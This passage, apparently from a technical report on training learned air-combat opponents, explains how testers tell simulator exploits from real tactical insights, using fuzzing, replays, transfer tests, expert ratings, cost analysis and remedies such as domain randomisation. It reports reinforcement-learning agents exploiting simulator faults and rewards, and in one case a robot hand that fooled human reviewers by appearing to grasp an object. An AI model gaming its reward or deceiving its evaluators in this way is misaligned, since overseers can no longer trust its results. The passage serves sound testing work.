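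### Fuzzing the physics engine

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for wrong behaviour. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) applied it to four physics engines: Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Stanford's Nimble and Taichi.

A random test has no known correct result to compare against, so the testing program PhyFu relies on the fact that, without friction or chaos, two different starting states cannot lead to the same final state under the same forces. PhyFu slightly alters a starting state, then adjusts the altered state step by step to make it produce the original final state. If the final states match while the starting states still differ clearly, the engine has computed the motion wrongly. If the adjustments never produce a match, the engine's gradients, which estimate how a change at the start would affect the end, are wrong.

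Of 80,000 inputs, 5,932 triggered an error, though the researchers regard 341 of these as possible false alarms. Many inputs can trigger the same bug, and the team had traced seven bugs by publication. When several objects collided at once, Nimble applied each push twice and doubled the total momentum. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step, so it mishandled objects that touched in between. More inputs exposed wrong gradients than wrong motion, but most reinforcement learning doesn't use an engine's gradients.

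PhyFu first tries the inputs that differ most from those that caused no error. This typically raised the number of errors found by 30% to 40%, because some bugs appear only in rare situations, such as multiple collisions. A learned opponent's search is guided more strongly, because its reward favours the errors that help it win.

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, describes related fuzzers that mostly test a robot's control software rather than the simulator's engine. RVFuzzer, for example, alters a vehicle's control settings until the vehicle becomes unstable. A test team could similarly send a combat simulator commands that no pilot would give, such as reversing the stick at every step or firing two missiles in the same instant.

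### What the reward curve hides

The reward curve shows how often an opponent wins but not how. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that it can also hide large errors in the physics. They trained agents to swing up a double pendulum, with extra reward based on a formula for its energy. When the formula used a mass that was wrong by 10%, 30% or even 100%, the agents learned about as fast as with the correct one. Only an error of 300% slowed them noticeably. Although the error was in the reward and not in the simulated motion, the result shows that successful training is weak evidence of correct physics.

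Because both sides improve in self-play, testers can learn more by playing each saved copy of the policy against a fixed set of older opponents. With 200 fights per check and a win rate near 50%, the difference in win rate between two checks has a standard deviation of five percentage points, so a jump of 20 points is very unlikely to be luck. The jump may still come from a sound new tactic, so testers can use it only to decide when to look for an exploit. If the policy learns an exploit gradually, the win rate won't jump.

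Statistics on behaviour, such as the counts of moved and locked boxes in hide-and-seek, give more detail. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a traffic model that developers can steer towards goals such as speed. An early version scored well on speed although most of the agents it steered had stopped moving. The researchers showed this by counting agents that moved less than 0.1 metres per step and comparing average speeds with recorded traffic. For a dogfight, useful figures include the range and angle of each hit, how close the aircraft came to each other and the time spent at the limits of the controls.

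Testers can run a clustering algorithm on the same figures to group similar wins, then watch a few from each group. If 2% of an opponent's wins depend on an exploit, a tester who watches 50 wins at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. If the algorithm puts those wins in their own group, watching one of them may be enough to find the exploit. Clustering fails when nobody recorded the figure that would distinguish those wins, such as the seeker's height in hide-and-seek.

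Another warning sign is that an opponent operates far from the conditions in which engineers have checked the simulator. In Singh's audit, a policy that mostly walked strayed 1.9 times as far from the recorded data as the original researchers' policy did, while the policies that always fell strayed much farther. But a sound new tactic can also take an opponent into unchecked conditions.

### Watching replays

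Expert reviewers can spot implausible behaviour that no one thought to measure, but they may not be able to see its cause. In one of Zhou and colleagues' recordings, a robot puts a can in a basket and lets go. The can's speed then jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single four-millisecond physics step. That step falls between two video frames, so a viewer sees the can fly away but can't see why.

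Nobody can watch millions of fights, so developers would like software to do it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, collected 1,000 video-game clips, half of them with physics failures. Gravity was wrong in 40% of the failures (in one, a police car hovered above a street), and objects passed through each other in 13%. The best automatic detector classified 69% of the clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 62% of the failures and wrongly flagged about 24% of the normal clips.

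At those rates, if 1 replay in 100 contained a failure, the detector would flag about 2,400 of every 10,000 replays, and only 62 of the flags would be right. Newer AI models may do better. But the collection consists largely of glitches that players noticed and posted online, whereas no video would show that a radar had revealed too much or that a missile had kept its speed too long.

### Replaying a fight with one change

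Zhou and colleagues built a tool, SimuGuard, that records every physics step. It flags cases when contact sets an object moving faster than gravity or the robot could. It can then replay the episode exactly or with one setting changed. Exact replay has to begin at the first step, because PhysX, the physics engine RoboTwin uses, cannot perfectly restore a saved state once objects are touching.

The records showed that PhysX reported an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the basket's thin wall when the two were not touching, then threw the can out to remove the overlap. The researchers traced the error to a fixed threshold in the collision code. When they ran that code outside the simulator on 20 of the recorded positions, all 20 false contacts reappeared. With the smaller threshold from a later version, none of them did, and four real contacts did not change. With this change,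 one robot policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts at five tasks with containers, up from 89, while its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed.

Human reviewers need to check the tool's flags. Five engineers agreed that 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can task were physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks fewer than a third of the flags were correct.

This kind of test can also mislead. The researchers replayed 21 failures on the can task with a cap on how fast PhysX may push objects apart, and 18 became successes. But 14 of the 21 also became successes when the can was ten times as heavy, and 12 did with more rounds of calculation per step, although neither change stops PhysX from throwing the can. A changed outcome alone therefore doesn't identify the cause. As a control, the researchers applied the cap briefly to 133 episodes without a fault, and no outcome changed. On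 another task, they kept the cap on for whole episodes and let the policy react. This changed the task itself, and success fell from 90% to 50%, even though only 2 of the 20 episodes had contained the fault.

A tester who removes part of a combat simulator may mistake an opponent's ordinary reliance on that part for an exploit. If an opponent stops winning without its radar warning receiver, it may have exploited an error in how the simulator models the receiver, or it may have needed a receiver to win.

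### What a drop in win rate proves

Altering a feature slightly is often more informative than removing it. In the earlier example of the long-range missile, a smaller L makes the missile lose speed sooner. Suppose engineers estimate L at 30 kilometres, plus or minus 10%. With L at 30, the missile flies 41.6 kilometres before it is too slow to hit. With L at 27, the lowest value in that range, it flies 37.4 kilometres. Testers run the same opponent at both values without retraining it, unlike DeepMind, which retrained its StarCraft agents for each action limit. The opponent wins 90% of its fights when L is 30 and 35% when L is 27.

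The table gives 95% confidence intervals for different numbers of fights.

| Fights at each value | Win rate at L = 30 km | Win rate at L = 27 km | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70–97% | 18–57% | 25–73 |
| 100 | 83–94% | 26–45% | 43–65 |
| 1,000 | 88–92% | 32–38% | 51–58 |

Even 20 fights at each value of L are enough to show that the opponent depends on L. A thousand fights measure the drop more precisely but cannot show which value is right. Without better missile data, the forecast for the real missile remains somewhere between 35% and 90%, and perhaps outside that range if L is above 30 or the simulator has other faults.

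The fights also have to be independent. If a simulator has no randomness, repeating the same start 100 times provides only as much evidence as one fight. A team that tests 20 parameters, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should expect one false alarm on average, although chance would almost never produce a drop as large as this one.

Any opponent might do worse with a weaker missile, so testers should also make the same change for a scripted opponent. If the scripted opponent's win rate falls only from 60% to 52%, the learned opponent depends on L far more than the task requires. Testers can also try intermediate values. If the learned opponent's win rate drops sharply between 29 and 28 kilometres, it has probably learned to fire from the very edge of the missile's range.

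### Running the policy in a second simulator

A transfer test changes many features at once, including some that nobody thought to vary. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. They generated difficult roads in two driving simulators, ran each road in both, and predicted a failure only where the two agreed. They checked these predictions against a detailed simulation of a particular one-sixteenth-scale electric car. The two simulators together predicted failures in that simulation better than either did alone.

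This supports using a second simulator, though the reference was also a simulation. The experiment was not a strict transfer test, because the team trained or adapted the networks for each simulator. Testers could apply the equivalent rule to a learned opponent by counting a tactic only if it wins in both simulators. This would reject many exploits, but also any sound tactic that one simulator models badly.

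Two simulators can disagree even when neither has a bug. Xiao and colleagues decided against comparing engines because engines model elastic materials and step through time differently. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can in its basket in 300 positions, PhysX threw it out in 91% of them, while MuJoCo, the engine used for hide-and-seek, did so in 5%. An engine's behavior can also depend on its settings. By default, a third engine, Bullet, pushed overlapping objects apart about as gently as MuJoCo, but it pushed them apart ten times as fast when the researchers raised one setting.

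Agreement between simulators is weak evidence that a tactic isn't an exploit if the simulators share a part. A 2026 simulator still used the gun model from the AlphaDogfight Trials, so a head-on attack could win in both simulators.

### Explanations as a debugging aid

Explanation methods try to show why an agent acts as it does, for example by marking the parts of an image that influenced a decision. In August 2026, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, proposed measuring how far these methods help someone repair a faulty agent. They had not yet run the experiment, and in their design an AI coding agent does the repairs instead of a person. The score is

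(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken),

where P is the agent's performance. It is 0 if the repair achieved nothing and 1 if it restored the agent fully. To find out what an explanation adds, they plan to compare this score with that of a coding agent that had no explanation.

Rachum and colleagues review earlier studies, including some that tested how well people find an agent's flaws. In a 2021 study, non-experts examined an agent that played Space Invaders but could not see its own ship. When they saw how slightly different scenes would change its actions, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. In another study, people who could query an agent's behaviour became better at finding faults, but those who watched a fixed set of highlights made more correct first guesses. Rachum and colleagues predict that some explanations will do harm by drawing attention to a true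 but irrelevant symptom.

Testers could use an explanation of an opponent's behaviour to choose which feature to vary next. The explanation might show that the opponent fires as soon as the range drops below 64 kilometres, but testers would still need missile data to know whether such a shot can hit.

### Using the exploiting agent as a tester

Game developers want to find players' exploits before release, so they treat an agent that finds them as a success. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) describes small test levels built at the games company Electronic Arts. In one, a wall had no collision surface. A scripted agent that followed a prepared map of walkable areas went around the wall and missed the error. A learning agent, rewarded for getting closer to its goal, soon walked through the wall. In another level,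 learning agents found all five places where a player could get stuck. The system performed about as many actions per second as 3,000 human players.

The researchers had planted these faults, so the results do not show how many unknown ones such agents would find in a full game. They do suggest that learning agents suit the work, because the agents start without built-in assumptions about how a game is meant to work and may try to move through walls.

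*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes rewarding an agent for finding simulator errors. The agent looks for the policy whose score in the simulator differs most from its true score, and the developers train the simulator to shrink that gap. The method needs a source for the true score. For a fast missile model, a slower, more detailed model could provide it, but the comparison would miss any error the two models share.

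A trained agent tests only a small part of a simulator, because it settles on whatever behavior earns the most reward. In Bergdahl and colleagues' maps, agents spread evenly over a level early in training and concentrate on one near-optimal route by the end. Testers should therefore keep records from early training too. They should also retrain the agent after every repair, since the next exploit may appear only once the most rewarding one is fixed. The humanoid robot that learned to lift a box in a video model went through seven rounds of correction.

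A training run that finds no exploit is weak evidence that none exists. If ten independent runs find none, the chance that another run would find one could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With only five such runs, it could be as high as 45%. Both figures apply only to runs with the same reward, length and learning method, and an enemy's developers may choose different ones.

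## Telling an exploit from a tactical insight

Testers can change one feature of a simulator and replay the fights to learn which part of it a learned opponent depends on. They must then decide whether the opponent would still win in reality. They can ask whether it still wins in a more accurate model, whether anyone can name the physical fact that explains the win, whether a real enemy's equipment and crew could carry out the tactic, and whether experts would adopt it after seeing it. None of these questions is reliable alone, and the answers often conflict.

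### Why surprise is a poor test

Go players first took AlphaGo's Move 37 for an operator's mistake, but it later became accepted play. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver explains that the move looked wrong because players learn to make a "shoulder hit" only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, and AlphaGo made one on the fifth. Lucas Baker, who was explaining the match to colleagues at DeepMind's London office, had to pause because he had not expected the move. Marc Lanctot, who had helped build AlphaGo, and the others in the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out the program's plan. Lanctot cites a 2023 study that found human players have since improved because of such moves.

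A similar case occurred in poker in 2017, when a program called Libratus beat top professionals, sometimes by betting about $10,000 when the pot held only $100 or $200. Strong players had long avoided such "overbets" because they associated them with weak players who bet everything for no reason. After losing to Libratus, they began to use overbets too. A reviewer who judged Libratus by whether it played like a professional would have rejected one of its best tactics.

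Behaviour can also depend on a simulator error without surprising anyone, as when the hide-and-seek agents locked up every box.

### Whether the win survives a more accurate model

Whether a tactic also works in the system being simulated is the question closest to the definition of an exploit. Researchers could tell that an agent was exploiting an error when it made fireballs vanish in a learned copy of Doom, because they could run the same agent in the original game.

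Military testers rarely have the original, but they may have a more detailed simulator than the one used for training. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from Norway's defence research establishment whose training simulator leaves out gravity and air pressure to run fast. Developers can replace it with a more detailed one. In reality, an aircraft that climbs 3,000 metres from a speed of 300 metres per second, with just enough thrust to balance drag, slows to about 176 metres per second. Without gravity it would not slow at all, and an opponent could learn to rely on that. A simulator with gravity would expose this exploit. It could also reveal sound tactics that the simple one cannot represent, such as diving to gain speed.

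The extra detail has to be in the right place, since the head-on gun attack would survive any improvement to the flight model alone.

A policy with a sound tactic can also fail in the better model because it learned exact timings that no longer fit. Testers can check this by training a new opponent in the better model. If the tactic reappears, it probably does not depend on the part they improved. Its absence is weaker evidence, because the new opponent may have found a different tactic that earns more reward.

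Sometimes no more accurate model exists. For example, if nobody outside an enemy's armed forces knows how well its newest missile holds its speed, testers can only compare several guesses.

### Whether anyone can name the physical fact

When a tactic works for a real reason, someone can usually explain that reason. For example, an aircraft that dives away from a missile slows it by making it fly through denser air. Nobody can give such a reason for box surfing, because it needs a push without an equal and opposite one. Testers can look for a reason without building anything.

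However, people can find a plausible reason for almost any manoeuvre. In the Have Remy flights, an AI agent flew a modified F-16 to dodge simulated missiles, and it once made an odd left turn. James Wang, who was on board, told Aerospace America that the agent banked right and then pushed the nose away, so the crew floated out of their seats, before it dived. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said that pilots would not recognise some of the agents' manoeuvres as traditional missile evasion.

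The turn is physically sound. An aircraft that banks right and pushes the stick forward directs its lift down and to the left, so it turns left and descends. But a fighter that can pull 9 g can usually push only about 3 g, so the turn is much wider. The quick descent into denser air might make up for this, or the agent might have learned a movement that happens to confuse the simulated missile. The flight showed that a real F-16 can perform the manoeuvre. Testers would have to compare it with an ordinary turn against several missile models to find out whether it is a good escape.

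Testers also need to check the size of the physical effect that a tactic relies on. A tactic can rely on a real effect, such as missile drag, and still fail in reality because the simulator makes that effect slightly too strong or too weak.

The opposite mistake is to reject a tactic because nobody can explain it yet. Baker could not explain Move 37 when he saw it. The lack of an explanation is harder to excuse in air combat than in Go, because a manoeuvre depends on forces, sensors and weapons that engineers can measure one by one.

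### Whether a real adversary could do it

Whether a behavior is an exploit or a tactical insight depends on what the opponent represents. Repeated negative-g turns would be hard for a crew to bear but would not be a problem for an uncrewed aircraft.

This question helps testers catch superhuman reactions and impossible knowledge, but it can miss tactics that a real enemy could try but that would not work. Any pilot can fly straight at another aircraft and fire, but whether the shells hit depends on the gun, which the question leaves out. Testers also need to know what equipment the enemy has, so the answer can change within a few years. An agent's perfect knowledge of its target looked entirely artificial in 2020, but by 2026 an infrared sensor on a real aircraft could supply part of it.

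### Whether experts would adopt it

Adoption is strong evidence in Go and poker because players can try a new tactic under the real rules and see whether they win. Even so, some experts reject tactics that work. Dharna and colleagues describe Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. It played Germany, traditionally a land power, with a fleet and left the border with France weakly defended. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, believes experienced players could improve their average results by copying this opening, but does not play it in full because of the risk of throwing away a game that would otherwise go well.

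The opening succeeded partly because most players of France misread the German fleet as no threat and so did not attack. If they learned to attack, the opening might stop working. A true tactical insight can therefore lose its value once experts know about it.

Fighter pilots cannot always try out a tactic as game players can. Their training rules forbid head-on gun attacks, so they cannot practise the shot and find out how often it would succeed. When testers ask whether they would adopt it, the pilots' answers reflect how plausible the shot seems and how dangerous it would be in training.

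Experts who judge from recordings can also approve a behavior that only appeared to happen. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from people who watched video clips and chose the better attempt. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it was grasping the object when it wasn't. An air-combat opponent is usually not rewarded for impressing reviewers, so this kind of deception is less likely, but a recording can still omit the fault that decided a fight.

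### Test pilots and the X-31

*Classifier systems in combat* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2000) describes a 1990s project in which fighter pilots evaluated tactics found by a machine. A classifier system is a collection of if–then rules, and a genetic algorithm produces new rules by recombining ones that have done well. The researchers ran the system in simulated one-against-one fights to find tactics for the X-31, an experimental fighter, against a conventional fighter.

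The X-31 could stay under control after a stall, when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce normal lift. According to NASA, it did this partly by directing its engine exhaust. The Los Angeles Times' *New Experimental Fighter Can Turn on a Dime, Pentagon Says* reports that a Navy pilot held it at 70° to the oncoming air for about 40 seconds in September 1992, while other advanced American fighters commonly stayed below 20° to 45°. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *29 Apr 1993* records a 180° turn beyond the stall with a radius of 475 feet. A conventional fighter in a level 9 g turn at 400 knots has a turn radius of about 1,600 feet.

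The learned manoeuvres successfully used the ability to fly beyond the stall against the conventional fighter, and test pilots judged the results favourably. Flying beyond the stall was a known capability that a real aircraft had demonstrated in flight, so it was not an artifact of the simulator. Those flights do not prove that the learned tactics would have won real fights.

The pilots did object that the X-31's opponent followed a fixed strategy. A tactic can rest on sound physics and still win only because the simulated enemy never reacts to it. Improving the flight model would not reveal this, because the fault lies in how the developers modelled the enemy.

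Smith and colleagues followed the pilots' advice and let both aircraft learn. This removed one weakness, and both aircraft developed interesting strategies. But it also made it harder to measure whether a new manoeuvre was any good, because of the "red queen effect", in which each side's progress masks the other's, as it did in the hide-and-seek scores.

### How instructors rated learned opponents

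*Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020) tested a more systematic way of using expert judgement. Professionals had written four sets of behaviour for teams of four simulated enemy fighters. Toubman generated four more with dynamic scripting, a method that selects rules from a list and gives more weight to rules that lead to wins. Sixteen serving F-16 pilots from the Royal Netherlands Air Force, in teams of four, flew against the opponents in a simulator without knowing which ones a machine had produced.

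Five weapons instructors then watched recordings and rated the enemy's behaviour on nine items, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings were statistically equivalent on six items, including these two:

| Item | Handwritten opponents | Learned opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Flew with realistic movement | 3.82 | 3.70 |
| Behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 |

The ratings differed on two other items. The learned opponents more often came close enough to matter (3.92 against 3.18) and more often reacted to the pilots' weapons zone (3.33 against 2.75). Toubman takes both as signs that the learned opponents were more challenging. The result for the ninth item was inconclusive.

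"Equivalent" here means only that the data ruled out a gap between two averages larger than a set margin, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.94 points across the six items. The instructors watched only 16 recordings, from two of the teams, and agreed with one another moderately well (0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement).

The raters found realistic movement, the item most relevant to simulator errors, the hardest to judge. They left it blank on 10 of 52 forms, and some said they had no way to assess how the aircraft flew. The comparison could also have missed a fault in the simulator's physics, because both kinds of opponent flew in the same simulator and the fault could have affected both, leaving their ratings equal.

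One instructor commented that several of the learned opponents' manoeuvres were interesting for training but unrealistic, because they brought no direct tactical advantage. Toubman suggests that developers might filter out such manoeuvres in future. Toubman had already excluded an earlier version that swung back and forth between attacking one aircraft and defending against another, thinking it might be quite effective in automated fights but was too unlike a human to use with pilots. The instructors never saw this behaviour, the strangest the method had produced. Most of what they saw was close to the professionals' work because the list contained the professionals' own rules and variants of them, whereas a neural network trained by reinforcement learning is not restricted to such rules.

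Toubman concludes that the learned opponents were valid for training "to a moderate extent", but in an interview with Militaire Spectator called them at least as good as the handwritten ones. The ratings better support the more cautious claim. They are reasonable evidence that instructors would accept such opponents, but weak evidence that the opponents' wins did not depend on simulator artifacts.

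Toubman also criticises a 2013 study by Teng and colleagues, in which fighter pilots rated opponents on qualities such as predictability, skill and aggression. The study did not explain which scores would be desirable. A high aggression score could describe a good opponent or one that ignores the risk of collision.

### The head-on gun attack in four parts

FedScoop reported that experts were about evenly split on whether the AlphaDogfight Trials mattered for future air combat or were just for show. Both camps had a point, because the winning attack combined parts that should be judged differently.

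The agent's precise aim was probably a real ability. It did not depend on the faulty gun, and the simulated F-16 could not turn harder than a real one. This conclusion is provisional because nobody has published measurements of how steadily such an agent holds its aim in a real aircraft.

The quick kills depended on the damage rule, which was an artifact of the simulator. It modeled a gun that never misses a target inside its cone, and no real enemy could have such a gun.

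Perfect information was also an artifact, though its importance is harder to estimate. According to DeMay and colleagues, the human pilot's headset was supposed to provide the same information the agent received, and its display included the target's distance, direction and closing speed. Unequal access to data therefore explains the 5–0 score poorly, although a program can use exact numbers faster than a person can read them.

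The missing uncertainty would matter more against a real enemy than it did in the contest, because a gunner who must aim ahead of the target needs to know its distance as well as its direction. If the target is 3,000 feet away and moving sideways at 200 feet per second, and a shell takes 0.6 seconds to arrive, the gunner must aim 120 feet ahead. A 10% error in the distance shifts the aim by about 12 feet, enough to miss a fuselage seen from the front.

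Indifference to collision would be a serious error in an opponent that represents a pilot who wants to survive, but it could be accurate in one that represents a cheap drone its owner is willing to lose.

The attack, as the agent flew it, was an exploit, because its quick kills came from the damage rule. A narrower tactical insight may still hold, that a machine can aim well enough to take brief head-on shots that pilots pass up. Testers can test this with a realistic gun and sensors.

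The other cases are easier to judge:

| | Box surfing | Leaving the control region | Vanishing fireballs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate model | Fails if agents can push only against the ground | Fails once the built-in AI cannot take over | Fails in the original game |
| Physical fact | None: the push has no equal and opposite force | None: it depends on a software boundary | None: it depends on wrong predictions |
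| Real adversary | Impossible for a person on a crate, possible for a robot with propellers | Possible only with a better commander to hand over to | Impossible: moving aside does not erase a shot |
| Expert adoption | Unlikely for the ride, plausible for using a ramp the other side left standing | Unlikely: another program won the fight | Unlikely |
| Verdict | Exploit, with a usable idea about ramps | Exploit | Exploit |

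Surfing is an exploit if the seekers represent people or ground robots, but a robot with propellers could surf by pushing against the air.

### What each mistake costs

Some developers would discard every win that looks implausible. This saves time, since most strange wins in an unproven simulator probably come from faults, and it protects trainees, who may learn bad habits from an unrealistic enemy. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* treats realistic, humanlike behaviour as a requirement for pilot training, but suggests letting agents explore with few restrictions when the aim is to develop tactics.

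The argument against discarding every implausible win is that testers never learn how many would have worked, so they have no reason to stop dismissing real surprises. Developers can introduce the same bias before training starts. DeMay and colleagues warn that when developers use expert knowledge to reward intermediate steps, they fix part of the solution in advance and may keep the agent from finding the best one.

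The better choice depends on the odds and the costs. Let p be the chance that a tactic would work for a real enemy, M the cost of missing a real threat, and W the cost of preparing for a false one. Discarding the win costs pM on average and accepting it costs (1 − p)W, so discarding is cheaper only if

p < W / (M + W).

If a false threat wastes 6 months of an engineer's time and missing a real one does as much harm as losing 60, the threshold is about 9%. Testers can also examine the win first. Suppose this takes half a month and gives the wrong answer one time in five, whether or not the tactic is real.

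| Chance that the tactic is real | Cost of discarding (months) | Cost of accepting (months) | Cost of examining first (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 18.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

With these figures, examining a win is the best choice when the chance that it is real lies between about 3% and 26%. Below that range, testers can reasonably discard the win, as they could with box surfing or a vanishing fireball. But small chances add up, so a team that discards 40 unrelated wins, each with a 5% chance of being real, has an 87% chance of discarding at least one real threat.

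When an air force considers a tactic for its own crews, the worse error is instead to accept a false one, which could lose an aircraft and its pilot. Missing a good one leaves pilots with the tactics they already have. If W is 60 and M is 6, discarding the tactic has a lower expected loss than accepting it unless it is at least 91% likely to work. An air force's test programme could therefore reasonably prepare its aircraft for a drone that shoots head-on, even if the air force refuses to teach the shot to its pilots.

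## Correcting a simulator and approving it for learned opponents

Once testers confirm an exploit, developers can repair the simulator, change the reward or change how the opponent trains. The right choice depends on what is wrong and how much anyone knows about the real system.

| Remedy | Works best when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the model | Engineers can find the fault and know the right answer | Retraining the opponent and repeating earlier tests |
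| Forbid or penalise the behaviour | Nobody can change the simulator | The fault remains, and a sound tactic may disappear with the exploit |
| Add noise and delay | The opponent knows too much or acts too precisely | Too much of either makes the opponent weak |
| Randomise parameters | Engineers know a value only within a range | Longer training and a more cautious opponent |
| Fit corrections to real data | Engineers can measure the real system | Test flights, and corrections that hold only near the recorded conditions |

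### Patching the model

Only a patch or a fitted correction makes the simulator itself more accurate. A patch can be as small as a lower threshold in the collision code, which in the RoboTwin tasks stopped the basket from throwing out the can and hardly affected other tasks. But to correct an error, engineers need to know what should happen instead. They can measure how shells from their own gun scatter, but may have no data on how an enemy's newest missile loses speed.

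A patch also makes old results hard to compare with new ones. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) trained agents to drive in a PlayStation racing game. An update then changed how the cars handled, which changed the achievable lap times, so the researchers had to add a second set of results.

### Penalising the behaviour

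Fuchs and colleagues could not patch the game's physics because they had no access to them. Their agents earned reward for progress along the track. Without a further penalty, the agents ground along the walls instead of braking for sharp curves.

None of the Gran Turismo papers reports that touching a wall made a car faster. Fuchs and colleagues note that contact costs acceleration, and they attribute the agent's wall contact to the way training discounts later rewards. With their setting of γ = 0.982 and ten decisions per second, a reward five and a half seconds away counts for only 37% of its value, so the agent undervalues braking now. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes hitting the wall as an efficient way to save time, and *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*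 (2024) describes agents using walls to change direction quickly. In those two accounts, the agents use walls to do some of their braking and steering, which would wreck a real car. The fault therefore probably lay partly in the reward and partly in how mildly the game treats collisions.

A fixed penalty for each contact failed. When it was small, the agents ignored it, and when it was large, they braked fully and stood still. Fuchs and colleagues instead made the penalty proportional to the car's kinetic energy:

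r = progress − c·v² while the car touches a wall, and r = progress otherwise,

where v is the speed and c is 0.0005. If the units are metres and seconds, a car at 50 metres per second gains 5 metres per decision and loses 1.25 for touching the wall. At 10 metres per second it gains 1 and loses 0.05. A fixed penalty of 1.25 would outweigh all the progress of the slow car, so a beginner that keeps bumping into walls would do better by stopping. The 2024 paper multiplies speed by contact time, which makes the penalty equal to the distance the car slides along the wall.

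With the energy penalty, the agent learned to brake before curves and beat the fastest of about 52,000 human players by 0.15 seconds on one track. The penalty worked because the researchers had noticed the behaviour and could describe it in a formula. It would not prevent a related trick that nobody has seen. In a hide-and-seek simulator, for example, agents that could no longer leave the arena pushed the ramps out of it.

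A penalty can also remove too much. If the organisers of the AlphaDogfight Trials had penalised every head-on attack, they would have prevented the undeserved kills but learned less about how precisely a machine can aim.

### Adding noise and delay

Adding noise and delay addresses faults in the information a learned opponent receives and in the control it has. Fuchs and colleagues delayed their trained driver's decisions, without retraining it, to test how much it depended on fast reactions.

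| Added delay | Time lost per lap | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 ms | Almost none | Still faster than the best human |
| 50 ms | 0.3 seconds | Among the ten best humans |
| 100 ms | 1.4 seconds | Brakes too late for the sharpest curve and hits the wall |
| 150 ms | More than 6 seconds | Often hits the edge of the track |

People take about 200 milliseconds to react, so this driver's margin over the best human depended on reacting faster than a person can. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that an agent trained with the delay might cope better with it. Developers would choose a learned opponent's delay according to what the opponent represents, since 200 milliseconds suits a human pilot but would handicap a simulated drone.

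The kind of noise matters as much as the amount. Suppose a simulator adds an independent error, with a standard deviation of 10 feet, to every reading of a target's position. A policy with memory can average ten readings and cut the error to about 3 feet. In the AlphaDogfight gun model, the cone had a radius of 9 feet at a distance of 500 feet, so the agent could still aim well with an error that small. A real sensor may instead be off by 10 feet in the same direction for several seconds, and averaging does not reduce that error. Developers who add only independent noise may think they have removed an unfair advantage when the agent has learned to filter the noise out.

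### Randomised training

Randomised training, which roboticists call domain randomisation, changes the simulator from one episode to the next. It has five steps:

1. Engineers list the parameters they are unsure of, such as friction, drag, sensor error and delay.
2. They choose a range for each parameter, ideally from measurements.
3. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value for every parameter and usually does not reveal it to the agent.
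4. The agent plays the episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise its average reward over all the draws.
5. Testers run the finished policy at values across the range and beyond it.

If ξ is one set of drawn values, training now maximises J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)], the policy's expected reward averaged over ξ, instead of its reward at one fixed ξ.

In the earlier example, the long-range missile's loss of speed depends on a length L. Its greatest range against a target that turns and runs at launch is 0.636 × L. An agent trained with L fixed at 30 kilometres learns to fire from just inside 19.1 kilometres. If L is really 27 kilometres, the missile can reach only 17.2 kilometres, and every such shot misses.

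Now let the simulator draw L evenly between 27 and 33 kilometres.

| Distance at launch | Share of draws in which the missile can reach a running target |
|---|---|
| 21.0 km | 0% |
| 19.1 km | 50% |
| 18.0 km | 79% |
| 17.2 km | 100% |

Flying 1.9 kilometres closer doubles the share of the agent's shots that can reach the target. With each aircraft approaching the other at 300 metres per second, this takes about three seconds, so the agent stops firing from the edge of the range unless those seconds are very dangerous. It gives up some performance if L really is 30, because it has then flown closer than it needed to.

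More generally, suppose an exploit gains g in a fraction φ of the draws and loses l in the rest. Training favours it only if

φg > (1 − φ)l.

An exploit that gains 1 point in 2% of draws and loses 0.2 points in the rest loses 0.176 points per draw on average, so training discourages it.

The same inequality shows which exploits survive randomisation. If φ is 1, the exploit is always worth using. In the crude missile model, firing at once was never worse than going closer when the chance of a kill was fixed at 50%. This holds for any fixed chance p, because firing at once scores p and going closer scores p − q(1 + p), where q is the chance of dying on the way. Drawing a new p for every fight would therefore never give the agent a reason to go closer. The simulator's error is to leave out the missile's loss of energy, which no value of p can represent. Similarly, varying the friction under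 the boxes in hide-and-seek would not stop agents from surfing unless friction became stronger than their push.

Exploits also survive if attempting them carries no penalty, because any positive φ is enough when l is zero. In one simulator described earlier, an agent could request a countermeasure at every step without penalty for requesting it too early, so randomising the distance at which countermeasures work would not discourage constant requests. A policy with memory may also infer the drawn value during the fight and choose an exploit that works for it.

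Training in several simulators could remove some exploits that depend on a missing effect, because different developers may leave out different things. An exploit would survive if every simulator lacked the same effect. Strand and colleagues hope that their system's interchangeable simulators will make agents more robust, but their published experiment did not test this, because they trained a wingman to hold formation at a constant altitude in a single simple simulator.

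### Fitting corrections to real flights

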